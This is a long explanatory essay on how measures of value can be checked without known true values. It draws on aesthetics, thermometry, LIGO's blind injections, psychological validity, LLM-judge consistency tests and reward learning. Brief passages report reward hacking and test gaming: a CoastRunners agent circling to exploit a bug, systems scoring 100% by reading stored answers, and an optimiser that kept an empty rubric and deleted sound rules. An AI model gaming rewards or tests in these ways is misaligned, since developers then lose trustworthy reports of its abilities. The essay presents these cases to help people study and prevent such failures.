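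Hume allowed for some personal taste: he thought a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and that no standard could settle which preference was right. This matters to the artist because her base problem is to find pictures she will still like a year from now, so a judge's verdict is useful to her only as a forecast of what she will like. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, an essay that builds on Levinson, treats all standards of taste as ways to predict which works will give people the most pleasure. If she wants to predict her own pleasure, she may do better to consult someone who had her taste five years ago than someone with all five of Hume's marks of a good judge.

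She should also ask what the critics are judging. Astral Codex Ten separates several things that people call good taste, including sensitivity to what delights the senses, to what is new, and to a tradition's sense of balance and composition. A critic who is excellent at spotting novelty may be no help to someone who wants a picture for her bedroom. The essay adds that critics can agree for bad reasons. If they all condemn novels that depart from a narrow style, writers will stop producing them, and any that still appear will seem strange to everybody. Agreement among critics is stronger evidence if they judged separately, without reading each other's reviews.

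### Can taste be written down or passed on?

Frank Sibley argued in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) that no judge can fully write down her taste in advance for an artist to apply. He distinguished plain features, which anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can notice, from aesthetic features, such as being graceful, garish or balanced, which take taste to notice. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and gently curving sides, which a critic can point to. But no list of plain features guarantees that a vase is delicate. Another vase with pale colours and curving sides may be insipid.

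Sibley accepted that plain features can rule out an aesthetic description, as a picture entirely in pale greys cannot be garish. He also accepted that a work's aesthetic features depend on its plain ones, so a slight change of colour or line may make a graceful drawing clumsy. But he denied that someone without taste could work out from a description that a drawing is graceful. A critic persuades people by getting them to look again rather than by deduction.

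One reply is that the artist doesn't need a guarantee. A formula that is usually right about the pictures it is applied to would be very useful, and Sibley's argument doesn't rule one out. This leaves open whether anyone has found a good numerical measure of beauty. She might get a formula that no critic could write down, because a program can learn from people's ratings without anyone stating a rule.

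But she would then have to check it against somebody's taste, because she could not see that it was right just by reading it, as she could with a rule for marking arithmetic. The philosopher Kendall Walton raised a further difficulty in 1970, arguing that how a work looks depends on what kind of work people take it to be. Hume's critic would find an enormous hand ugly in a realistic painting but unremarkable in a cubist one. A program trained only on realistic paintings might mark down every cubist painting.

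Richard Wollheim proposed a stronger restriction, the *acquaintance principle*, in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). Under this principle, a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and people can hardly ever pass such judgements on to each other. The way people talk gives it some support, since someone who has only read about a film can say that it is three hours long, but it would be odd for her to say that it is beautiful. If Wollheim is right, a judge could not simply tell the artist that a formula picks beautiful pictures.

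Defenders of aesthetic testimony point out that people often choose films on the advice of friends and do better than they would by choosing at random. People also believe, on the word of others, that some lost paintings were beautiful, though nobody alive has seen them. The odd remark about the film may be odd only because calling something beautiful suggests that one has seen it. If so, someone who hasn't seen the film would mislead others by calling it beautiful, but might still know that it is.

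In 2011 Robert Hopkins distinguished the view that testimony cannot give people knowledge of beauty from the view that it can, but that people ought not to form their own aesthetic judgements that way, much as a student ought not to copy the answer to an exercise even if the answer is right. The second view is compatible with everything the artist needs, because she wants a formula to run overnight, and her belief in it doesn't have to count as an aesthetic judgement of her own for that.

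In 2004, before his experiment with Kinkade's paintings, Meskin offered a different explanation. He argued that testimony can give people knowledge of beauty, but that it often fails to do so for art because so many people who talk about art are unreliable, influenced by snobbery and fashion. On this view, the artist can learn from a judge's testimony if she can find a reliable judge, which brings back Hume's question of how to recognise one. She can at least use Hume's marks and the blind tests.

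### Aiming at a taste one does not have

The artist may want the better taste for herself. Agnes Callard discusses this kind of change in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her main examples is a student in a music appreciation class. The student wants to love classical music, but for now it often bores her. If she already valued it as music lovers do, she would not need the class. If she only wanted a good grade, getting one would satisfy her even if she had not come to love the music.

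Callard answers that the student acts on a *proleptic reason*, one she knows to be provisional. She has some idea of what is good about the music, perhaps from one passage that moved her, and she expects to understand it better later. So when a symphony bores her, she treats her boredom as a sign that she has more to learn, and her reasons improve as she learns more.

One objection is that the student doesn't need a special kind of reason to take the class. People she trusts tell her that the music is rewarding, which is an ordinary reason. This does seem enough to explain why she enrols, but it explains little about how she decides, halfway through a symphony, what to listen for. She has to base that decision on what she has begun to hear for herself.

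A more serious objection is that a student could go through the same process and come to value something worthless. Suppose she joins a group that admires its leader's terrible poems. She blames herself for being bored, studies hard, and eventually loves them. Looking back, she will say she has learned to see their value. Callard treats aspiration as learning, which assumes that there is something to learn. Callard explains how a person can sensibly pursue a taste she does not yet have, but that person still needs a way to tell which tastes are worth pursuing.

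L. A. Paul is less optimistic about such choices. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned otherwise, and some also change what people care about. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, does the first, and having a child may do both. In another of her examples, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted, and they say that their new life is wonderful and that no human could understand why.

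Paul's argument starts from the usual theory of rational choice. According to this theory, a person should work out the expected value of each option,

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

where each p is the probability of an outcome and each v is how good that outcome would be for her. Someone who has never tasted durian may know that she will either like it or dislike it, but she doesn't know what either would be like. So, Paul says, she cannot fill in the values in the way the theory requires.

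Critics reply that someone who has never tasted durian can use other people's reports to estimate how much she would like it. Suppose that seven in ten people with tastes like hers rate durian +8 and the other three rate it −6. The expected value of trying it is 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6 = 3.8, compared with zero for not trying it. She still has no idea how it tastes, but she has a good reason to try it. Paul answers that people should not make the most personal choices of their lives by consulting statistics and ignoring their own point of view. She suggests asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. That may be a good question about having a child, but it is not an objection to using the reports as evidence.

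The reports are less helpful when the experience will change the person's standard. Suppose the artist would now give a set of nearly empty pictures 2 out of 10, but would give them 9 after a year-long course in minimalist art. Even if everyone who takes the course ends up delighted with such pictures, she learns only how she would score them by her new standard. Their delight, like the vampires', doesn't show whether the new standard is better than the old one.

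Callard objects that Paul pays too much attention to single leaps, since most people acquire a taste gradually and can reconsider as they go. Gradual change helps, but someone can still drift a long way by steps that each seem fine at the time, as the admirer of terrible poems did. Hume's argument with the bad critic gives more protection against this, because at each step the learner has to agree that a small fault or merit is of a kind he already responds to when it is obvious. The artist could ask anyone who offers to improve her taste to convince her in the same way.

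The artist can also ask people who have given up the taste, such as those who studied minimalist art for a year and then stopped. They can say whether they miss it, whereas vampires cannot become human again and say which life they preferred. If she asks only people who are still studying minimalist art, she will hear mostly from those it suited.

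## How can a measure be checked when the true values are unknown?

The artist's advisers can tell her what they like, but nobody can look up a picture's true score to check the one a formula gives. Scientists once had the same difficulty with temperature. They had thermometers long before they had an accepted temperature scale, and different thermometers gave different readings. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists chose between them.

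An instrument maker could fill one glass tube with mercury, another with alcohol and a third with water. She could mark each tube 0 at the level the liquid reaches in melting ice and 100 at the level it reaches in boiling water, then divide the length between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The three thermometers would agree at both ends. But in a bath where the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water 26, according to Chang's figures in *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on his book.

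Chang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the *problem of nomic measurement*, where "nomic" means having to do with laws of nature:

1. A scientist wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. She cannot observe X directly, so she infers it from something she can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. To do this she needs a law that gives X for each value of Y.
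4. To test the law by experiment she would have to know both X and Y, but she needs the law in order to know X.

Even the marks at 0 and 100 on a thermometer were hard to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, and that the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists eventually got a steadier mark from the steam above boiling water.

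De Luc also tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points would mix to a temperature halfway between the two, so a correct thermometer would read 40 on his 80-degree scale. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. Under John Dalton's theory of heat, such mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and under René-Just Haüy's they were cooler. To settle the disagreement, they would have needed a thermometer they could already trust.

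Another response is to define the mercury thermometer as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* objects that this makes the choice of standard arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists have chosen standards based on evidence and replaced them with better ones.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault tested thermometers by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. The test required hardly any theory of heat.

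1. He assumed that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chang calls this the *principle of single value*.
2. He took several thermometers of one type and varied something that ought not to matter. For mercury thermometers he varied the kind of glass, and for air thermometers the density of the air inside.
3. All the thermometers agreed at 0 and 100.
4. He compared their readings at higher temperatures.
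5. If they disagreed, he rejected the type, because they could not all be right.

Mercury failed, as his readings in degrees Celsius show:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Mercury in Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 150.15 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 251.44 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | – |

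The table includes the air thermometer only to identify each temperature. Even without that column, the last row shows that two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees.

Air thermometers did much better. Regnault compared two, one filled with air at about three-quarters of the other's pressure. Both read 95.57 at the lowest temperature above freezing that he tried, and at the highest they read 339.68 and 339.39. He concluded that only the air thermometer could be trusted above 100°C.

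To correct for the air in the thin connecting tubes, Regnault took its temperature with mercury thermometers, even though he had just discredited them. Chang thinks this was legitimate because the tubes held very little air, mercury thermometers agree well at moderate temperatures, and the test compared the final readings, regardless of how Regnault obtained them.

But passing the test does not prove that a thermometer is right. Suppose someone re-marks every air thermometer so that a reading of t becomes t²/100. Then 0 and 100 stay the same, and 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before will still agree, so if the old scale passes, the new one does too. Regnault had shown that air thermometers agree with each other, but not that air expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature.

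The test may also not settle which type of instrument to use. Two types might each pass and still disagree. Regnault found that a thermometer filled with a different gas read 317.73 when the air thermometer read 320.68, and that difference alone could not show which thermometer was wrong. Every type might also fail. A type that has passed might fail later when somebody varies something else, so a scientist has to judge when to stop testing.

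### How later standards corrected earlier ones

Chang's answer to the circle is that scientists can begin with a standard that is good enough to use, without knowing that it is right. They use it to build a better one, which may then show where the old one was wrong. He calls this *epistemic iteration*.

People first judged temperature by touch. They trusted early instruments because the liquid rose when they put the bulb into something that felt hotter. They could then use the instruments to correct the sense of touch. If a person holds one hand in cold water and the other in hot, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer gives one reading, and people trust it over touch, the sense they first used to check thermometers.

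William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, went further by defining temperature through the theory of heat engines instead of the behaviour of a particular substance. He and James Joule then connected this definition to real gases by experiment. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, they established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with the new scale. This gave Regnault's choice a justification he could not have had in 1847.

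The process resembles reflective equilibrium, so it raises the same worry that people may only be making their mistakes more coherent. But Regnault's test was informative because it could fail. He could not make the mercury thermometers agree by wanting them to, whereas a person with a prejudice can reinterpret whatever troubles him.

Measurements can agree and still be wrong. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer that he had checked against an air thermometer. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that, according to NYU's slides on a later chapter. The accepted figure today is about −38.8°C, so all seven instruments were off by more than a degree.

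### A detector for something nobody had detected

Regnault could at least be sure that baths have temperatures, but nobody had ever observed gravitational waves when the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them around 1970. These waves are tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber used large metal bars that should vibrate when a wave passes. Six other groups looked for the waves and did not find them.

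The sociologist Harry Collins argued that the physicists faced a circle, which he called the *experimenter's regress*. They needed a good detector to find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, but a good detector is one that gives the correct result, and the correct result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth. If they do, Weber's detector may have been the good one. Collins thought no experiment could break the circle, and that physicists broke it by negotiation, influenced by their careers and interests.

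He contrasted this with a kind of laser that another physicist, Harrison, struggled to build. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Collins accepted that here "the circle was readily broken", because everyone agreed that a working laser could vaporise concrete. The gravitational-wave physicists had no such agreed test.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who writes about the philosophy of experiment, replies that Weber's critics had something almost as useful, because they could put pulses of known energy into their own detectors. They did so and detected the pulses. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis. If a method misses signals that are certainly there, its other detections are hard to believe.

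Weber suggested in reply that real waves produced longer pulses, which his method would be better at finding. Collins's objection has most force here, since a planted pulse tests a detector only if real waves would affect it in a similar way. But the critics also looked for long pulses, applied Weber's method to their own data, and still found nothing.

Other evidence against Weber's claim did not depend on what gravitational waves are like. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. No wave, whatever its properties, should produce coincidences between recordings made at different times. According to Nautilus, physicists had agreed by 1975 that his claim was unsubstantiated.

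Franklin wrote the account of this dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (2002), so it is one side's version. He concedes that no formal rule determined how many errors were too many, and that the case is unusual because physicists can normally be sure that a planted signal is a fair substitute for a real one. Collins seems right that the physicists had to use judgement. But this doesn't show that careers and interests decided the matter, because the critics' reasons would have been good whoever offered them.

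### Planting a signal in secret

Planted signals became routine with later detectors. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory (LIGO) has two sites in the United States, each with two long arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts, and lasers measure the difference. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) explains how physicists imitate this by pushing on a mirror at the end of one arm. Since 2015 they have done this with a second laser beam. The control system then shortens the other arm, much as it would respond to a wave. The scientists compare the signal they put in with the one their analysis recovers.

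*The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014) reports that researchers planted thousands of signals at scheduled times in the original LIGO detectors. A small team planted a few of them without telling the analysts, and one of these blind signals tested the whole process, including the people involved.

On 16 September 2010 both LIGO sites recorded a fake signal, planted to look like two massive objects spiralling together. The analysts knew that it might be fake but agreed to treat it as real. They alerted telescopes, looked for faults in the instruments, and calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and in March 2011 the collaboration voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal had been planted when somebody then opened a sealed envelope in front of about 300 people.

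The analysts had found the planted signal, but some of their details did not match those in the envelope. They thought the signal came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, when it was supposed to come from a black hole and a neutron star elsewhere in the sky. Within hours they discovered that the mistakes had been made in planting the signal. The secret team had used old software with an outdated model of the signal and a wrong sign at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for this, LIGO reports, they recovered the right values. If the organisers had only marked the analysis against the envelope, they would have blamed the analysts for the secret team's errors.

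Planting a signal tests whether a detector finds what is there, but not how often it reports a signal when nothing is there, so the analysts also needed the estimate about noise. A push on a mirror is not exactly the same as a gravitational wave. Biwer and colleagues say that the difference is well understood and matters only at high frequencies, but that the laser is too weak to imitate some nearby mergers of neutron stars at those frequencies. Scientists can also plant only the kinds of signal they have thought of, and according to LIGO's account, the first real detection might look nothing like the exercise.

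The first direct detections came from pairs of black holes. LIGO's scientists checked them by adding similar artificial signals, this time openly. Biwer and colleagues report that LIGO ran no blind tests in the upgraded detectors' first observing run and planned none for later runs.

### Checking a measure by its predictions

Psychologists cannot produce a known amount of anxiety in a person. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed another way to support a psychological test, which they called *construct validity*. A construct is the quality that the test should measure but nobody can observe directly. A psychologist first states how the construct should relate to other things, forming what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, and then checks whether the test scores fit these expectations.

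A questionnaire about anxiety can be checked by testing predictions about its scores, without knowing anyone's true level of anxiety. Scores should be higher on the morning of an examination than a week later. People who score highly should tend to have faster pulses when they speak in public, and a treatment that calms people by other measures should lower their scores. The scores should not depend much on vocabulary, or the questionnaire may be measuring how well people understand the questions.

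If a prediction fails, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experimenter may have measured people's pulses carelessly. The physicist Pierre Duhem made the similar point that experiments always test several assumptions together. Regnault avoided much of this trouble by assuming almost nothing. A psychologist with a rich theory can make more predictions, but has more possible explanations to consider when one fails.

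A measure's predictions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Among children aged five to twelve, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Shoe size would therefore predict which children know more words, write longer stories and are in higher school years. Someone who checked only those predictions might conclude that shoe size measures reading ability. A term of extra reading lessons would expose the mistake, because the lessons would improve the children's reading without affecting their shoe size.

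For this reason the psychologist Denny Borsboom defines validity differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, he holds that a test is valid only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This is a definition of a good test, while Cronbach and Meehl's method is a way of looking for one. A psychologist who accepts Borsboom's definition still needs evidence that the quality causes the differences in scores, and predictions about what happens when she intervenes are some of the best evidence she can get. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains, more practically, that researchers who measure happiness often avoid saying what they think it is. They then have no theory from which to make these predictions.

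### What each test would miss

These cases suggest several checks that someone can make without knowing any true scores:

| Test | Question | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Do the measure's own verdicts contradict each other? | A steady bias, such as always preferring the longer answer |
| Expected invariance | Does the verdict stay the same when something irrelevant changes? | Any error that the change leaves as it was |
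| Agreement of independent measures | Do measures that work in different ways give the same result? | An error that they share |
| Planted cases | Does the measure find what someone put there? | Failure on real cases unlike the planted ones |
| Network of predictions | Do the scores predict what else should happen? | Measuring something that merely goes with the target |

Regnault's comparison of glasses is a test of invariance. Agreement between instruments is the strongest evidence when they have little in common. Biologists who see the same pattern of dots in a cell through an ordinary microscope and an electron microscope have good reason to think the dots are real, because two devices that different would be very unlikely to produce the same illusion.

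The artist can use most of these tests on her two substitutes. If both give high scores to the same pictures, that is only modest evidence that the pictures are good, since both rely on models that may have been trained on many of the same images. If their scores disagree, she knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The distances that researchers calculate between reward functions have the same limitation. A planted case is easier to interpret. She can take ten pictures she likes, add an ugly blot to a copy of each, and reject a formula that gives the blotted copies higher scores.

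Invariance is harder to apply to pictures. She might expect a formula to give a picture and its mirror image the same score, but some artists think a composition works in only one direction. She first has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that decision is already part of a standard. Even the principle of single value may fail. If two thermometers give different temperatures for the same bath, at least one is wrong, but if she gives a picture 8 today and 5 next week, she may have been right both times about how much she liked it.

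### Consistency tests for judge models

Developers often check a judge model against verdicts from people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that human verdicts are a good standard, because people agreed with each other only 63% and 66% of the time in two well-known collections of them. Their test, SAGE, needs no human verdicts. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. A judge compares every pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and can call a tie.

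SAGE calculates two figures for each question. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places:

IPI = (pairs with inconsistent verdicts) / 15

This tests invariance, because the order of the answers should not matter. *Weak total order violation* (TOV) tests self-consistency. It is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits, so at least one verdict has to change.

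In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2%, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues used an easy set of answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set in which all six answers came from the same model. The thirteen model judges were far less consistent on the hard set, where even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases. People did no better, with an instability of 0.332 on the more complex tasks, where on average about 6.5 of their verdicts would have had to change to form a consistent ranking.

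A judge can get a perfect result on both measures without reading the answers. If it calls every pair a tie, swapping the answers changes nothing, and its verdicts fit a ranking in which all six are equal. A judge that always picks the longer answer also gets a perfect result, provided no two answers are the same length. Both judges are like air thermometers with a distorted scale.

Feng and colleagues therefore had to show that consistent judges are also accurate. To do this, they used benchmarks with known answers. The judges' ranking by consistency closely matched their ranking by accuracy, with correlations of about 0.8 on LLMBar and nearly 0.9 on RewardBench 2. Relying on human labels after criticising them is partly defensible because the labels differ in quality. Feng and colleagues used the part of LLMBar that pairs a correct answer with a wrong one designed to look better. These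 planted cases leave less room for differences of taste. The result for RewardBench 2 is less independent, because some of SAGE's questions came from it.

The correlations also compare different models, and stronger models are probably both more consistent and more accurate. SAGE is therefore useful for choosing among existing judges, but the correlations don't show that making a particular judge more consistent will make it more accurate. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric for a question before comparing the answers, instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%. The judges may have been applying better criteria, or the same poor ones more consistently.

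### Judges with known error rates

If a developer can afford a few human verdicts, she can use a bad judge without trusting it. In Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, the aim is to estimate how often a model fails, not to grade each answer correctly. Let θ be the true failure rate, a the share of real failures that the judge flags, and b the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The share of all answers that it flags is then

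r = b + (a − b)θ

and so θ = (r − b)/(a − b). Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 20% of good answers, and flags 34% of answers altogether. The true failure rate is (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 20%, well below the 34% that the judge's flags suggest.

The rates a and b are themselves estimates. If people have found only 10 failures and the judge caught 9 of them, its true rate could easily be 75% or 95%. Shen and colleagues use the human-labelled answers to set a range for each rate. They then look for the values of θ, a and b that best fit both those answers and a much larger set marked only by the judge, keeping a and b within their ranges. Each range has a 75% chance of containing the true rate, given the labels. If the judge caught 9 of 10 failures, the range is roughly 71% to 94%, and if it caught 90 of 100, the range is roughly 86% to 93%. If the true rate lies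 outside the range, the method gives a biased answer, but with few labels the steadier estimates more than make up for this bias.

In tests, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that estimates the judge's error rates separately for higher-confidence and lower-confidence answers did up to about 30% better than the strongest competing method. The gains were largest when human labels were scarcest.

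The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same model. This matters because a judge may catch far more of a weak model's mistakes than a strong model's, as one of Zhou and colleagues' judges did (68% against 17%). Suppose a developer measures the judge's error rates on the weak model and uses them for the strong one, which actually fails 40% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of good answers from either model, it will flag 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.17 × 0.4 = 9.8% of the strong model's answers. She will estimate the strong model's failure rate as (0.098 − 0.05)/(0.68 − 0.05), or about 8%. She needs new, accurate human labels whenever the model changes.

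### Where reference labels come from

Reference labels often come from weaker sources than their name suggests. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a benchmark for judges of code quality, made up of 54 software directories, each scored from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of them. Wahi scored the other 39 with a model he had adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average. A judge that agrees with this benchmark mostly agrees with another model, and may share its mistakes.

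A useless judge can agree with good labels better than a working one does. In an early prototype, a program rewrote a judge's instructions and kept the version whose scores were closest to the reference. One version replaced the whole rubric with a meaningless placeholder. The judge then produced no usable scores, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The original judge had tended to give 4s and 5s, which were further from the human average than a constant 3. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program kept the empty rubric. RubricCraft makes a related point, that a rubric's scores do not reveal its quality. Testing the judge on a deliberately broken program would have caught the problem, because a judge that gives a broken program the same score as a good one cannot be measuring quality.

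Wahi also used what he calls *canary cases*, which no system can pass legitimately. They test whether a system fails when it should, whereas ordinary planted cases test whether it succeeds when it should. He had reason to use them because some of his systems had scored 100% by reading a stored copy of the answers, when they could actually solve only 68% of the cases. His report covers one developer's systems and ten small sets of tests, so it can show that such failures happen but not how often.

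In another of his cases, software reversed some of the human contract reviewers' decisions when loading them. An optimiser treated the reversed labels as correct and deleted sound rules from a system's instructions to match them. LIGO's analysts also got results that differed from the envelope, but they looked for the cause before changing their methods, and found an error in the envelope's contents.

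## Can a reward function be learned without knowing the best behaviour?

The artist could have a program learn a new formula from her choices instead of using a ready-made one. She has picked favourites in hundreds of rounds without knowing what the best possible picture would look like, and those choices contain information about her taste that she may be unable to put into words.

Programmers have a similar reason to learn reward functions from people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that found a bug and scored highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. A programmer who sees this can patch the reward function and try again, or try to learn a better one from what people do or which of two options they prefer.

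### Learning from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that scores well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour assumed to be good and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Suppose a driver always takes the coast road to work, although the motorway is ten minutes faster. A program might infer that she values the view more than the ten minutes.

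She might also be avoiding a toll on the motorway. The program could find out by watching her on days when there is no toll. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that watching optimal behaviour in enough different environments would settle questions like this. Another difficulty is that a reward function that gives every route zero also fits her behaviour, because it makes all routes equally good. Early methods avoided this by looking for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

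Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming that a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is its value to her. If three roads are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the driver, e^v is about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so she would take them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A program can therefore learn what she values even if she often falls short of the best behaviour, and may even use what it learns to drive better than she does, which a program that simply copied her could not do.

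But she still has to drive fairly well, and the method treats her mistakes as random. If a man who is trying to give up doughnuts buys one every time he passes a bakery, the method will infer that he values doughnuts highly. Armstrong and Mindermann say that systematic failings like this limit the method's use on any task people don't find trivial.

### Learning from comparisons

*Preference learning* asks less of people. Someone looks at two objects, such as two pictures or two answers from a language model, and says which is better. She doesn't have to be able to make a good one herself, and neither of the two has to be good. Researchers then train a *reward model*, a program that scores objects, until its scores fit her choices. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) lists several ways of doing this, including one based on the *Bradley–Terry* formula:

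P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two objects. If the scores are equal, each object has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 1 more than B, e^−1 is about 0.37, so A's chance is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from choices. If the artist chose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the scores that fit best are about 1 apart. In practice she would compare many pairs once each, and the reward model would learn which features the winning pictures share.

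This is the rule for the driver's roads, applied to two options. If they are worth a and b, her chance of choosing the one worth a is e^a/(e^a + e^b), which is the same formula written differently.

The formula assumes that each object has a single score and that preferences depend only on the difference between two scores. If the artist prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, she must prefer A to C 88% of the time, since the two score differences of 1 add up to 2. The formula also assumes that the better object is always more likely to win, so it cannot represent a judge who is consistently wrong.

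Comparisons between pictures cannot reveal the overall level of the scores. If a programmer adds 100 to every picture's score, the differences stay the same, so nothing the artist says could reveal the change. The ranking also stays the same, so Armstrong and Mindermann regard the change as harmless, but the artist cannot tell from a score of 7 whether a picture is any good. To learn whether the overnight search has found anything worth hanging, she should include in her comparisons a picture she would only just be willing to hang.

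Gaps in the comparisons can do more harm. Suppose she compares landscapes only with landscapes and portraits only with portraits. Adding 100 to the landscapes' scores alone would contradict none of her choices, but every landscape would probably beat every portrait. If all the pictures she preferred had both curved lines and strong contrast, her choices also don't show which feature she likes. She can fix both problems by comparing the right pairs, just as the program could learn more about the driver on a day without tolls.

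### Three explanations of one choice

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that further observation would not remove. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. Suppose the artist picks picture A and leaves picture B. At least three explanations fit:

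| Explanation | Value of A | Value of B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | She takes whatever she values most |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | She takes whatever she values least |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | She takes A regardless of its value |

A program designed to please her should draw more pictures like A if she is rational and avoid them if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, her preferences don't favour any picture. Watching her make a thousand more choices would not show which explanation is right, because all three could fit those choices too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is short, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward function and produces exactly that behaviour.

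They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much value could be lost through this ignorance. *Regret* is the value an agent loses by not doing what is best by the true reward function. Suppose values run from −1 to 1 and a program has to choose A or B for the artist, knowing nothing about what she values. If it chooses A, and A is worth −1 to her and B is worth 1, its regret is 2, the largest possible. If it tosses a coin instead, it gets 0 on average when it could have got 1, so its average regret is 1. No strategy can guarantee an average regret below half the largest possible.

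When several explanations fit the evidence, people usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The anti-rational explanation looks contrived, so one might expect the principle to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any explanation that fits must determine everything the person does, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour.
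2. Each explanation in the table consists of that description and very little else. For the fully rational one, a programmer adds a line that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and another that makes her choose the highest value.
3. A sensible explanation has to separate what she values from the many biases that distort her choices, and this takes extra information.
4. So a preference for simplicity favours the explanations in the table over the sensible one.

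They prove the first two steps for any reasonable programming language. They need this condition because someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation could be written as a single character. They do not prove step 3, but they give good reasons for it. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for something, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such effect.

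Even if step 3 is wrong, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If we reverse all the values in the sensible explanation and assume that the person pursues the reversed values as badly as she pursued the original ones well, the new explanation predicts the same behaviour. Its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

### Adding assumptions or other evidence

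People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a program needs some too. They connect this with Hume's claim that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

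The Bradley–Terry formula already makes a normative assumption, that the better object is more likely to win. This rules out the anti-rational explanation, and hardly anyone would object. But the formula also treats every consistent tendency in someone's choices as part of their values. If people prefer long answers only because they look thorough, the reward model will learn to reward length.

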